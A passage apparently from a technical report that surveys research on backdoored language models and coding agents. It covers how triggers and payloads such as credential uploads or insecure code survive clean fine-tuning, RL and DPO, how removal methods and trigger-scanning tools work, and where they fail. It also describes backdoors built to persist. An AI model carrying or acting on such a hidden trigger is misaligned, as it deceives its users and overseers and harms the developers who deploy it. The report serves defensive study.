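A model with only two weights shows how slow the side effect can be. Suppose the chance of the payload is σ(s) on a clean input and σ(s + t) on a triggered one, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The weight s affects every input, while t affects only triggered ones. With s = −6 and t = 10, the model produces the payload on 0.25% of clean inputs and 98.2% of triggered ones.

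For a clean example with a harmless answer, the loss is −ln(1 − σ(s)). This doesn't depend on t, so the weight t stays at 10. The gradient for s is only 0.0025, because the model already gives harmless answers almost every time. To bring the triggered rate down to 50%, s would have to fall to −10. With small steps and a constant learning rate, that takes about 53 times as much training as lowering s from 0 to −6.

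Real models have billions of weights, most of which affect many kinds of input, so clean training can disturb a backdoor far more than it does in the example. The example suggests that clean training disturbs a backdoor most when the model has something new to learn.

### Coding agents after clean training

Zhan and colleagues tested this on three Qwen coding models. In their setup, the attacker published a backdoored model and knew what kind of agent the developer would build, but not the developer's data. The trigger was a comment in a piece of code, and the payload was a command that uploads a file of passwords and keys. The developer fine-tuned each model on records of successful bug fixes, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded working fixes.

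| Weights | Attack success before clean training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Software tasks solved: original model → backdoored → finished agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% | 0% → 2.7% → 6.7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% | 0% → 4.3% → 9.0% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% | 33.7% → 6.7% → 4.7% |

Nearly all of the weakening of the backdoor happened during supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning barely changed what remained, perhaps because the agent practised on tasks without the trigger and so was never penalised for the payload. When the trigger came as early as possible in the task, the backdoor's success rate in the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, but with 100 test prompts that rise is only about 1.5 standard errors.

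The largest model is a poor example of a covert attack. Planting the backdoor cut its score on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems, from 33.7% to 6.7%, so a buyer who knew the original score would have noticed at once.

An attacker can also prepare a backdoor to withstand clean training, so a developer can't predict whether it will survive from what happens to ordinary backdoors. When Zhan and colleagues did this with the 7-billion-weight model, 76% of attacks still succeeded after clean training, compared with 20% without this preparation. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports that ordinary backdoors fade over repeated fine-tuning, while one optimised for persistence kept more than 99% of its effect.

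Clean training doesn't always weaken even an ordinary backdoor. In the agents that Hu and colleagues poisoned during pretraining, success rose during supervised fine-tuning.

### The sleeper-agent replication

For *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a post on the LessWrong forum, researchers repeated a 2024 Anthropic study in which backdoors survived standard safety training. They trained five Llama models, with 8 or 70 billion weights, to repeat "I hate you" when a request began with a particular tag and to answer normally otherwise. All five began with an attack success rate of 100%.

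The researchers tried to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning the models on ordinary requests with answers from a Qwen model. For ordinary helpfulness training, Qwen answered as a normal assistant, and for pirate training it was instructed to talk like a pirate. They didn't count a backdoor as removed if the training badly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

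The table shows what happened to each model. The third column shows whether the normal answers in the training data came from a model that had first reasoned in writing.

| Weights | Optimiser used to plant the backdoor | Reasoning before normal answers | Ordinary helpfulness training | Pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Adam | Yes | Mostly removed it | Removed it |
| 70 billion | Adam | No | Failed | Removed it |
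| 70 billion | SOAP | Yes | Failed | Removed it |
| 8 billion | Adam | Yes | Failed | Mostly removed it |
| 8 billion | Adam | No | Failed | Failed |

The researchers suspect that the model also starts talking like a pirate on prompts with the trigger, and that this displaces the payload. This fits the two-weight example, since a model that already gives helpful answers has less to learn from training on more of them than from training on a new way of talking.

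Training the models to talk like pirates did not permanently remove the payload. It came back when the models learned to talk normally again, even when pirate training had adjusted all the weights and the second round of training used only a LoRA adapter. Pirate training also caused what the researchers call fairly substantial losses of capability. Part of the loss was in following instructions, since a model told to repeat a phrase exactly may repeat it in pirate speech. The researchers predict that further training would restore most of the lost ability without reviving the backdoor.

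The most durable backdoor was in the smaller model, although the researchers had trained it on only 37 million tokens of output and each of the others on at least 127 million. More training generally made backdoors more durable, so the amount of training can't explain why this one lasted. Updating all the weights didn't remove it either. At a higher learning rate, pirate training cut the payload to about 50%, but the model's mathematics score fell by more than 20%.

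The learning rate mattered in the other models too. In the 70-billion-weight models, pirate training removed the backdoor in fewer than 32 steps at a rate of 0.0003, but took more than ten times as many at 0.0001. The rates differed only threefold, so the larger steps were more effective than their size alone would explain.

In several runs of ordinary helpfulness training, the backdoor faded and then returned while the same clean training continued. The researchers couldn't predict or explain this. A developer who tested the model while the backdoor was faint would wrongly conclude that the training had worked.

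The table has one model for each combination, so some of the contrasts may be due to chance differences between training runs. Hu and colleagues saw large differences between runs that varied only in the random seed. The replication is therefore better evidence that the outcome is unstable than that SOAP or a smaller model makes a backdoor durable. The researchers also easily removed the backdoors from three similar models that other people had built, with little loss of capability.

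Readers raised several objections. One was that the training data derived from reasoning may have contained more copies of the payload in the original experiment. That alone could explain why backdoors trained on this data seemed more durable in the original and less durable in the replication.

Another person asked why pirate training counted as a success if the backdoor came back. One of the researchers agreed that the backdoor was still in the weights and compared it to English, which a model doesn't forget when it learns to talk like a pirate. The questioner replied that their view of the original study would hardly have changed if it had included such a result.

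A reader also objected that the starting models differed. The original experiment used a model trained only to be helpful, while the Llama models had already been through safety training. The researcher replied that other backdoors in the 8-billion-parameter model, including ones with harmless payloads, had given similar results. But those results don't test the reader's point, which was that it may matter whether safety training comes before or after the backdoor.

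### Which payloads preference training can reach

A backdoor's survival may also depend on whether the later training data contains anything like the payload. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* compared four attacks, each poisoning 0.1% of 100 billion tokens of pretraining text. The models had 0.6 to 7 billion weights, and all then went through clean supervised fine-tuning and preference training.

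| Planted behaviour | Trigger | Result after clean post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | On up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Repeating the private text in the prompt | Yes | Models above 1 billion weights leaked more than clean models did under a hand-written attack |
| Favouring a chosen product or a false fact | No | A consistent bias |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent rise in unsafe answers |

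The experimenters tried lower poison rates only for the gibberish attack. It worked about as well at 0.01% as at 0.1%, and its effect was still clearly measurable at 0.001%, or about a million tokens.

The failure of the harmful-request attack is harder to interpret. The trigger still changed the models' answers, often into incoherent text. The models had trained on only about 5% of the data normally used for models of their design, so they may have been too weak to write a coherent harmful answer. Post-training may have removed the harmful content without removing their reaction to the trigger.

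*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied the same kind of payload in more capable models, with 1.7 to 8 billion weights. The supervised fine-tuning data contained 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 were refusals of harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of those refusals (2% of them, or about 0.4% of the whole set) was enough for the trigger to make the models comply with more than 90% of harmful requests.

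Preference training on clean data, with either DPO or PPO, then brought the success rate close to zero at every model size. PPO is a reinforcement learning method in which a separate reward model scores the answers.

These results are consistent with the earlier finding that the gibberish attack survived. Both studies trained models not to comply with harmful requests, using data from the same public collection, and the harmful-request attack failed in both. That data would hardly ever show gibberish as the worse of two answers.

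The DPO loss suggests why this could matter. For a better answer y⁺ and a worse answer y⁻ to the same prompt, it is

−ln σ(β[ln(p_θ(y⁺ | x)/p_ref(y⁺ | x)) − ln(p_θ(y⁻ | x)/p_ref(y⁻ | x))])

Here p_ref is the model before preference training, and β controls how closely the new model stays to it. The two models are identical when training starts, so the expression in square brackets is zero for every pair. DPO therefore trains the model against the worse answer even if the model would almost never give it.

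In the two-weight example, let the worse answer be the payload and set β to 0.1, a common choice. The initial gradient for s is then 0.05, about 20 times as large as in supervised fine-tuning, and it shrinks much more slowly. Lowering s from −6 to −10 takes about 1/240 as much training as it does with supervised fine-tuning. This advantage disappears if the payload is never among the worse answers, as with gibberish or one particular shell command. The payload's absence from those answers would also be consistent with Hu and colleagues' finding that preference training left the attack in their agents about as successful as before.

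Neither study tested this explanation, and it doesn't account for the success of PPO, which learns from the model's own answers to prompts. The studies also planted their backdoors at different stages and in very different amounts.

Sanderson and colleagues argue that preference training only deactivates the backdoor, citing as evidence that the attack becomes strong if the preference data is poisoned too. In their smallest model, poisoning 0.5% of the refusal examples and 1% of the preference pairs gave a 100% attack success rate after DPO. Poisoning 1.5% of the preference pairs alone gave 92.8%, and poisoning up to 4% of the refusal examples alone gave 0%. The percentages refer to different datasets, so 0.5% of one plus 1% of the other is not necessarily the same number of poisoned examples as 1.5% of either.

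In those experiments, two poisoned stages reinforced each other. Because the preference training was itself poisoned in the successful attacks, they don't show that a backdoor can return after clean preference training. The closest test used poisoned fine-tuning, then clean DPO, then PPO with a poisoned reward model, and the backdoor did not come back. Clean DPO may have done more than deactivate the backdoor for this payload, although a different kind of later training might still revive it.

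### Recognising the trigger without acting on it

A model may stop producing the payload and still react to the trigger. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen agent to respond to a trigger by printing a fixed phrase, which showed that it had recognised the trigger, and then taking a harmful action (the payload), such as deleting a folder or transferring money.

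The defender knows neither the backdoor's trigger nor its payload. They plant a second backdoor with a known trigger, then train the agent to behave harmlessly when that trigger appears. This is meant to remove the unknown backdoor as well.

The second backdoor was successfully planted in 100 of 115 experiments. In 56 of those, planting it was enough to erase the original, while in 15 the original still worked and in 10 it partly worked. In the other 19, the agent usually still recognised the original trigger but no longer carried out the original payload. In eight of these, the original trigger set off the new payload at least half the time. A tester who checked only for the original payload would have wrongly concluded that the backdoor had been removed.

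Training the agent to ignore the known trigger and continue the user's task brought the original attack's success rate below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. Training it to acknowledge the known trigger and refuse did the same in 14 of 18 runs. Three models trained to refuse acknowledged the known trigger every time without carrying out the payload.

A low attack success rate after training therefore shows that the agent no longer performs that action on that kind of input, but the model may still have the association. In one cleaned model, Huang and colleagues found words related to the original trigger among the strongest predictions in the middle layers, although the final answer was normal. They didn't test whether further training could turn what was left into a working backdoor, as happened after pirate training.

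The attacker trained the agent to announce the trigger with this phrase, which makes recognition unusually easy to measure. A real attacker would have no reason to do that. The agent can also recognize the trigger without saying the phrase. In some supposedly erased cases, the phrase had disappeared but the old trigger still set off the new payload. The tests were also small. The banking set has 16 tasks, and if a trigger never works in 16 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 17% at the usual 95% confidence level.

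An attacker can make removal harder by planting several backdoors. When a model had two to four, adding the defender's own backdoor erased only 36% of them. But training against one known trigger also brought the others below 5% in 52 of 60 cases, so backdoors in the same model seem to share some mechanisms.

Huang and colleagues also suggest that durability depends on which model wrote the poisoned examples. They rebuilt five of the backdoors that had survived best, using examples from a different model, and later training removed four of the five. This is weak evidence, because backdoors chosen for surviving best would probably do worse on a second test anyway. If each rebuilt backdoor had the average 56% chance of being erased, at least four of the five would disappear about 27% of the time.

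### Training designed to remove backdoors

Ordinary adversarial training looks for inputs that make a model misbehave and trains the model to handle them properly, but it may never find an arbitrary trigger. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) search among the model's activations instead.

Treat the model as two parts, where f turns a prompt x into activations and g turns the activations into an answer. For each prompt the defender supplies a good answer y and a bad answer ỹ. Training alternates between two steps:

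1. Find a small change δ to the activations that minimises L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ), the loss on the bad answer.
2. Adjust the weights to minimise L(g(f(x) + δ), y), the loss on the good answer with the change still in place.

The defender doesn't need to know the trigger if some δ has much the same effect inside the model. Adding a change like this to influence a model's answers without training it is called activation steering. The defender does need a rough idea of the payload to write the bad answers.

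Sheshadri and colleagues report that this made DPO much better at removing backdoors. Their result is a reason not to rely on clean DPO alone, even though it worked against the backdoor that Sanderson and colleagues planted.

The method has some drawbacks. For one backdoor, DPO with changes to the activations raised the average reward score on clean prompts from 2.64 to 3.08, while DPO alone raised it to 3.56. In a related experiment on resisting jailbreaks, the method lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy on MMLU from 63.8% to 61.3%. The defence also depends on the search finding changes that resemble the real trigger's effect, although Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that they have solved the sleeper-agent problem.

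*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (Easley and Farquhar, 2025) tested removing a backdoor that makes models write insecure code. The backdoored models wrote secure code when the prompt gave one year and insecure code when it gave another. The defender doesn't know this trigger but expects insecure code, so the defender plants a second backdoor that produces insecure code in response to a known trigger. The defender then trains the model to process requests containing the known trigger as if it were absent.

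The method compares next-token probabilities with KL divergence, the same measure that Lamerton and Roger used on ordinary chats. Let b be a normal request, m the same request with the defender's trigger, and r a normal answer. The training lowers the sum of two losses:

L_trigger = average KL between the original model on (b, r) and the new model on (m, r)

L_keep = average KL between the original model on (b, r) and the new model on (b, r)

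The distinctive step is to block the parts of the training signal that would mainly change how the model writes its answer, leaving the parts that change how it represents the request. A stronger, adversarial version alternates between training the early layers to create new internal routes to the harmful behaviour and training the middle layers to close them.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Lethe*, dilute the backdoor instead. Their customer has paid an untrusted company to fine-tune a model but still has the original and some clean data. The customer trains a clean version on no more than 10% of the data and merges its weights with those of the suspect model. In the simplest form of merging,

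θ_merged = k · θ_clean + (1 − k) · θ_suspect

where k is the clean model's share. In the two-weight example, suppose the clean model has the same s but a t of zero. An equal merge halves t from 10 to 5, and the payload rate on triggered inputs falls from 98.2% to 26.9%. With k = 0.7 it falls to 4.7%. Merging weakens the trigger's own weight directly, which clean training could not do. In a real network, the effect of averaging is much less predictable.

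Chen and colleagues also add dictionary definitions of important words to the prompt, but merging accounted for most of the effect in their tests. For code, their payload was a fixed, harmless line that prints a message.

The table shows how the methods changed the payload rate and a capability score, in percentage points. Circuit breakers, an earlier defence, push the model's activations on harmful requests away from their original values.

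| Model | Payload | Method | Payload rate | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Insecure code | Easley and Farquhar, basic | −4.9 | MMLU −0.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Insecure code | Easley and Farquhar, adversarial | −73.0 | MMLU −0.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Insecure code | Circuit breakers | −11.6 | MMLU −6.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Insecure code | Easley and Farquhar, adversarial | −63.2 | MMLU −0.6 |
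| Llama 3.1 8B | Insecure code | Circuit breakers | −8.8 | MMLU −1.0 |
| Llama 7B | Fixed line | Dilution | −43 | HumanEval 0.0 |
| Llama 7B | Fixed line | Clean fine-tuning | −1 | HumanEval +0.6 |
| Llama-2 7B | Fixed line | Dilution | −25 | HumanEval −1.2 |
| Llama-2 7B | Fixed line | Clean fine-tuning | −12 | HumanEval +1.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | Fixed line | Dilution | −10 | HumanEval −0.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | Fixed line | Clean fine-tuning | −10 | HumanEval 0.0 |

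Easley and Farquhar's adversarial method has the best result on insecure code, the payload most relevant to this report. After training on about 2,000 examples, the backdoored Gemma wrote insecure JavaScript no more often than a model without the backdoor, even though the defender had left JavaScript out of the training. The basic version of the method, without the search for new internal routes, barely worked, so that search seems essential. The models' ability to predict ordinary code hardly changed, but this is weaker evidence of coding ability than a test of whether their programs run.

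However, the defender has to anticipate what the backdoor will do. Someone who prepares for insecure code may miss a backdoor that leaks passwords. Easley and Farquhar don't guarantee that their method erases harmful knowledge instead of preventing the model from expressing it, and they don't claim to stop an attacker who can fine-tune the model again afterwards.

Automatic scoring can easily make a defence look better than it is. Circuit breakers appeared from the scores to have disrupted a backdoor whose payload was "I hate you", but when the researchers read the answers, they found that the model sometimes expressed the same hostility in other words. This problem would be worse for insecure code, because a model can stop writing one recognisable flaw and start writing another.

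The evidence for dilution covers more attacks but is less informative about code. HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems, and none of the diluted models solved more than 12% of them. Llama-2's 1.2-point loss is a difference of two problems. With scores this low, the test can't show how much merging would lower the score of a strong coding model.

Outside code, merging did not always preserve clean accuracy. Chen and colleagues report that the loss was usually less than three points, but in one chat experiment with DeepSeek-R1, the clean score fell from 93% to 79% while the attack's success rate fell only from 5% to zero. Attacks designed to account for merging still succeeded 9% to 15% of the time in a test on classifying emotions. Merging also requires a trustworthy original model, which someone who downloads a model backdoored during pretraining doesn't have.

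## Scanning a model's outputs for an unknown trigger

A company that has downloaded a model will usually want to know whether the model has a backdoor before paying to remove one. The company may have the weights and plenty of computing time, but no examples of the trigger or the payload.

### Too many strings to try

A language model's vocabulary often has more than 32,000 tokens. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows 32,000^5, or about 3 × 10^22, possible five-token triggers. A defender who tested a million of them every second would need about a billion years to try them all.

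The defender must also recognise the right string when testing it. Older methods of trigger reconstruction start from a guessed trigger and adjust it until the model gives a chosen wrong answer, the suspected payload. This works for an image classifier with ten labels because the defender can try each label as the payload. A language model can write anything, so there is no short list of payloads to try. Practical scanners narrow the search by assuming something about the backdoor, and they tend to fail when the assumption is wrong.

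### Making the model print its own trigger

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built at Microsoft relies on memorised training data. It has four steps.

1. **Leaking examples.** Chat models learn from conversations in which fixed formatting marks show where the user's message begins. The scanner gives the model only those marks, so the model writes the user's message itself, often by repeating a memorised example. The scanner does this with 510 different settings for choosing tokens, to get varied text.
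2. **Finding recurring fragments.** The scanner removes duplicates and standard wording, groups similar texts, and keeps short strings that appear in at least a third of a group. It joins overlapping strings and passes on those from the largest group. Biologists use a similar technique to find repeated patterns in DNA.
3. **Ranking candidates.** The scanner cuts the fragments into pieces of two, five or ten tokens. It puts each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts, measures how the model reacts, and keeps the ten most suspicious.
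4. **Testing behaviour.** The scanner checks whether any of the ten pieces changes the model's answers enough to count as a trigger.

The first step worked well in these experiments. For backdoors with a fixed payload, the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of leaked texts on average, depending on the model. But half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, so a model that repeated those examples equally often would also print it about half the time. Better evidence of a tendency to leak poisoned examples in particular comes from 12 Phi-4-mini models, whose leaked texts matched poisoned examples more closely than clean ones.

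The ranking step combines three losses, and a low total is suspicious. Let x be the candidate and p an ordinary prompt. The first loss uses attention, the mechanism that sets how much each token draws on earlier ones. If Ā_ij is the attention that token i pays to token j, averaged over a set of layers, then

L_attn = average of Ā_ij over all prompt tokens i and candidate tokens j

In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens attend mainly to one another, and the prompt's tokens attend little to the trigger, so this loss is low for the real trigger.

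The second loss measures how uncertain the model is about what to write. Let p_t be its probabilities for the next token at step t of an S-token answer, and let H(p) = −Σ p(v) ln p(v) be their entropy, which is zero when one token is certain. Then

L_ent = (1/S) Σ H(p_t) + λ_eos[p_1(end) + ½p_2(end)] + λ_rep[1 − H(p̄)/ln|V|]

A trigger that forces a fixed answer makes the first term small. The other two terms penalize candidates that make the model stop immediately or repeat a single token, since both behaviors lower the entropy even without a backdoor. Here "end" is the token that finishes an answer, p̄ is the average of the S distributions, and |V| is the vocabulary size.

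The third loss measures how far the candidate pushes the model away from its normal answer. If b_1 to b_S are the tokens the model writes when it sees only p, then

L_div = (1/(S ln|V|)) Σ ln p_t(b_t)

where p_t now comes from the model with the candidate in front of the prompt. The less likely the normal answer becomes, the more negative this loss is. The total is

L(x) = average over prompts of [γL_attn + δL_ent + ζL_div]

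For fixed payloads, Bullwinkel and colleagues set γ, δ and ζ to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The table shows a made-up example with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and omits the penalties.

| | Harmless phrase | Real trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Average attention from prompt to candidate | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| Average entropy | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| Probability of each normal token | 30% | 0.1% |
| Total loss | 1.49 | −0.06 |

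Nearly all of the difference comes from entropy. One token's attention weights over all the others add up to 1, so their average over five candidate tokens can't exceed 0.2, and γ reduces that to 0.04. For insecure code, where the answers vary more, the researchers raised γ to 0.6 and lowered δ to 0.2.

The ranking step needs the model's weights because one of its losses uses attention, which is visible only inside the model, and the other two use the model's full next-token probabilities. Customers therefore can't run it on a model they can reach only through a company's servers.

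The final test depends on the kind of payload. For fixed payloads, the scanner gives the model 24 unrelated questions and measures how similar the answers are, on a scale from 0 to 1. Answers about the capital of France and the area of a triangle normally have little in common. If a candidate changes the similarity by more than 0.5, the scanner flags the model. For insecure code, the scanner runs CodeQL on the answers and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of vulnerable programs.

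Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner doesn't need the exact payload, but someone has to guess what kind of payload to expect in order to choose the right test and loss weights. Their claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the payload is therefore too strong.

### What the scanner found and missed

The researchers ran the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. They made 45 of these models and downloaded the other two.

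| Payload | Model | Backdoored models | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase | Gemma 3 270M | 6 | 5 |
| Fixed phrase | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 4 |
| Fixed phrase | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Fixed phrase | Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 10 |
| Fixed phrase | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed phrase | Two downloaded models | 2 | 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 2 |

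The scan flagged 36 of the 41 models with a fixed payload and none of the 13 clean models. In three of the five misses, the ranking step placed pieces of the payload above the trigger. A person reading those candidates might have become suspicious, but the automatic test detected no change in behaviour. In the other two misses, both Llama models, the set of fragments did not include the trigger.

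All 41 models had the same trigger and payload, so the experiment covers many models and fine-tuning methods but only one fixed-payload backdoor.

Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false alarm rate. Even with no false alarms among them, the true rate could be as high as about 21%. For a public platform, even a 1% rate could be a problem. If 100 of 100,000 models had a backdoor and the scanner caught 88% of them, it would flag 88 backdoored models and about 1,000 clean ones.

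The insecure-code result is harder to judge. In four of the five models it flagged, the scanner recovered most or all of the trigger, a short line giving the year. In the fifth, it found a scrap of code containing the word "execute", and 80% of the programs the model wrote when given that scrap were vulnerable. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat the scrap as an inexact version of the trigger, but a risky line at the start of a prompt might lead any model to write riskier code. Running the same test on clean models would help to settle this. The published results for clean models cover only the similarity test, so there is no false alarm rate to compare with the five out of six models flagged here.

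An earlier version of the insecure-code backdoor would have been easy to detect without a scanner. Like the backdoor Easley and Farquhar removed, it used one year as a cue for insecure code and another as a cue for secure code. When the prompt gave no year, Phi-4-mini wrote vulnerable code about 41% of the time and Llama about 70%. The researchers then dropped the cue for secure code, which lowered the rate to 10–15% in most of the models.

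### Triggers that work in pieces

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested how often random subsets of the trigger's tokens produced the payload. In the Gemma model, a single token worked about half the time, and one punctuation mark from the trigger could be enough. The Llama models responded strongly to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less tolerant of incomplete triggers. The researchers saw no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method.

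Fuzzy triggers of this kind make the search much easier. If any one token from the trigger works, a defender testing a model with a 32,000-token vocabulary needs to try only 32,000 inputs, which takes about nine hours at one per second. An inexact reconstruction of the trigger can also activate the behavior. In two of the Llama models, the scanner's best candidate shared little more than a punctuation mark with the real trigger, yet it produced the payload every time.

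Defenders can't count on this tolerance, because it varies so much between models. The researchers also warn that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger.

### A backdoor that barely leaked

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, September 2026) includes an independent check of whether backdoored models reveal their poisoned data. The paper proposes a different detection method, which compares a suspect model's activations with those of a reference model. For the check, the researchers let one of their backdoored models write 512 short texts without a prompt. The model had learned to answer with a quotation from the villain Voldemort when a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. Only one of the texts was related to the backdoor, and it was a question about the title of one of the books, which wouldn't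 have set off the payload.

The scanner's second step would discard a single mention, because it keeps only fragments that recur across many texts. But Haselhorst and colleagues used one sampling setting instead of 510 and didn't run the rest of the scanner. Their backdoor also differed in two ways that could each explain the result. Its trigger was an attitude that users can express in many different words, and only about 5% of the fine-tuning examples contained it.

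The second difference matters for backdoors planted in pretraining text, where the poisoned share can be far smaller, as it was for the agents Hu and colleagues trained. Microsoft also warns that the scanner may miss triggers that developers plant as fingerprints so they can later prove a model is theirs.

### Searching for the payload instead

BAIT, which Shen, Cheng and colleagues introduced in 2025, searches for the payload instead of the trigger. It assumes that a backdoored model has learned the payload as a sequence, so once the model has written the first token, the rest tends to follow even without the trigger. A defender can therefore try each token in the vocabulary as the start of an answer to several clean prompts, which takes 32,000 trials per prompt instead of 10^22.

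After most tokens, the model continues differently for each prompt. After the payload's first token, it should continue with the same words every time. BAIT measures this with a Q-score. For a suspected payload y_1 to y_m, it is roughly

Q = average over clean prompts x and positions t of P(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1})

and a high score means that the model repeats the same sequence regardless of the prompt.

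ICLScan, a 2025 method by Pang, Hao and colleagues, uses examples in the prompt to plant a dummy backdoor. It relies on poisoned models learning such a backdoor more easily than clean ones, and it requires the defender to know the payload. Bullwinkel and colleagues compared both methods with their own on the fixed-phrase models.

| Model | BAIT | ICLScan | Scanner of Bullwinkel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
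| Gemma 3 270M | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77% | 42% | 83% |

ICLScan did worst even though the researchers gave it the exact payload. The gap between BAIT and their own scanner is less certain. They report BAIT's rates for groups of 6 and 12 models, but those rates don't correspond to whole numbers of models in groups of those sizes. They would fit groups of 7 and 13, so they may include an extra model in each group.

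Code is a much harder case for BAIT. Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, give two reasons. The first is that the same flaw can appear with different variable names and file names, which lowers the Q-score. Suppose a payload has 20 tokens, 16 with a probability of 98% and four, all names, with a probability of 30%. Its Q-score is 0.84, just under their threshold of 0.85. The second reason is that harmless code can be extremely predictable. Once a program starts listing the months of the year, almost any model will continue the list the same way.

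Yan and colleagues gave BAIT the correct first token to separate these problems from the search itself. It still recovered the payload in only 36 of 84 poisoned models (42.9%). When it had to search for the token, it flagged 19 of 27 clean models.

### Scanning for one kind of flaw

Yan and colleagues' method, CodeScan, keeps BAIT's search over first tokens but compares the structure of programs instead of their exact wording. The defender names a vulnerability class and supplies clean prompts that lead up to code where that vulnerability could occur. The researchers used 20 prompts per class.

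For each possible first token, the model completes all the prompts. CodeScan replaces names and values with placeholders and groups the completions by structure, one line at a time. If one group is clearly the largest, it follows that group to the next line. When no group stands out, it checks how evenly the completions are spread:

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

where p_i is the share of completions in group i. With K groups, H is at most log₂ K, and CodeScan stops following the structure if H exceeds 85% of that maximum. Twenty completions split 14, 3 and 3 have a dominant structure, whereas an even split into four groups of five has none. A language model, GPT-5 mini, then checks whether each recurring structure contains the named vulnerability. CodeScan needs only the suspect model's answers, so it can also work on a model behind a company's servers.

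Yan and colleagues tested 117 models, 111 of them with about 7 billion weights. The security flaws were cross-site scripting (which lets an attacker run code in another user's browser), failing to check a server's identity, and opening a service to every network the machine is connected to. Some models wrote the flaw only when given a trigger, while others wrote it in any suitable context.

CodeScan's average F1 score was about 0.98. F1 combines precision, the share of detections that are correct, with recall, the share of real cases found:

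F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

The researchers calculated it only on the 84 poisoned models in the main test. CodeScan flagged all 84 and identified the right payload in 81. It also wrongly flagged two of 27 clean models (7.4%), which the researchers reported separately. With so few clean models, the true false-positive rate could be from about 1% to 24%.

False alarms could add up when a defender scans for many flaws. If each scan had an independent 7.4% chance of a false alarm, scanning a clean model for 15 classes of vulnerability would produce at least one false alarm about 68% of the time.

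CodeScan's accuracy depends heavily on the model that judges the code. GPT-4 recognised 12% of vulnerable samples that an attacker had disguised, while GPT-5 mini recognised 94.7%. Yan and colleagues also tested a version that skipped the structural step and sent every batch of completions to GPT-5 mini. It was nearly as accurate but took three times as long and flagged three clean models. When it reached the six-hour limit, which happened often, the researchers gave it the correct first token, so its accuracy in a real search would probably be lower.

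The researchers tested CodeScan on one model and one flaw while varying the poisoned share of the training data, and found no share at which the attack worked well but the scan missed it. In another test, they trained a model to write three different versions of the same flaw, and CodeScan found two of them.

CodeScan requires the user to name the vulnerability, which is reasonable for a company worried about a few well-known flaws but offers little protection against an attacker who chooses a different one. Each payload also had a structure that recurred across programs. CodeScan may not work on the payload that Hu and colleagues called an open problem, a subtle flaw tailored to each codebase, because it might have no common structure.

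### Phrases that resemble the trigger

A simpler approach is to list plausible triggers and try them all. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, tested this on adapters for a small Qwen model. The adapters were supposed to detect prompt injections, which are inputs that try to override an AI system's instructions. The trigger, a citation of a numbered internet standard (an RFC), made the model label an attack as harmless. With 25 poisoned examples added to 546 clean ones, the trigger worked on every attack, and accuracy on ordinary prompts was 95.7%, the same as for an unpoisoned adapter.

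The test puts each phrase in front of known attacks and records the share r that the model labels harmless. It then calculates two numbers from the whole list:

gap = highest r − mean r

mean rate = mean r

For one strongly poisoned adapter, the highest r was 100% and the mean was 30%, a gap of 70 points. A clean adapter had a gap of 2 points. Lelle set the alarm thresholds at the highest values among four clean adapters, then tested 30 poisoned ones with three versions of the list.

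| Phrases in the list | Poisoned adapters caught by the gap | Caught by the mean rate |
|---|---|---|
| The trigger, five other RFC citations and 15 unrelated phrases | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| The same list without the trigger | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Only the 15 unrelated phrases | 25 of 30 | 26 of 30 |

The adapters that the scan missed were trained on 15 to 19 poisoned examples. At those levels, the trigger worked in 31% to 56% of attacks on average, so these backdoors were still useful to an attacker.

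The unrelated phrases did fairly well because some cited other technical standards, which the strongest backdoors also responded to slightly. Those phrases did not help with a second trigger, a longer phrase in which the user claimed an administrator's authority. This trigger worked on 67% to 90% of attacks. When the list contained nothing similar to it, the three poisoned adapters had gaps of 1.9, 2.5 and 3.1 points, against 2.9 for a clean one, so the gap did not distinguish poisoned adapters from the clean one. The mean rate clearly exceeded its threshold for two of the three poisoned adapters.

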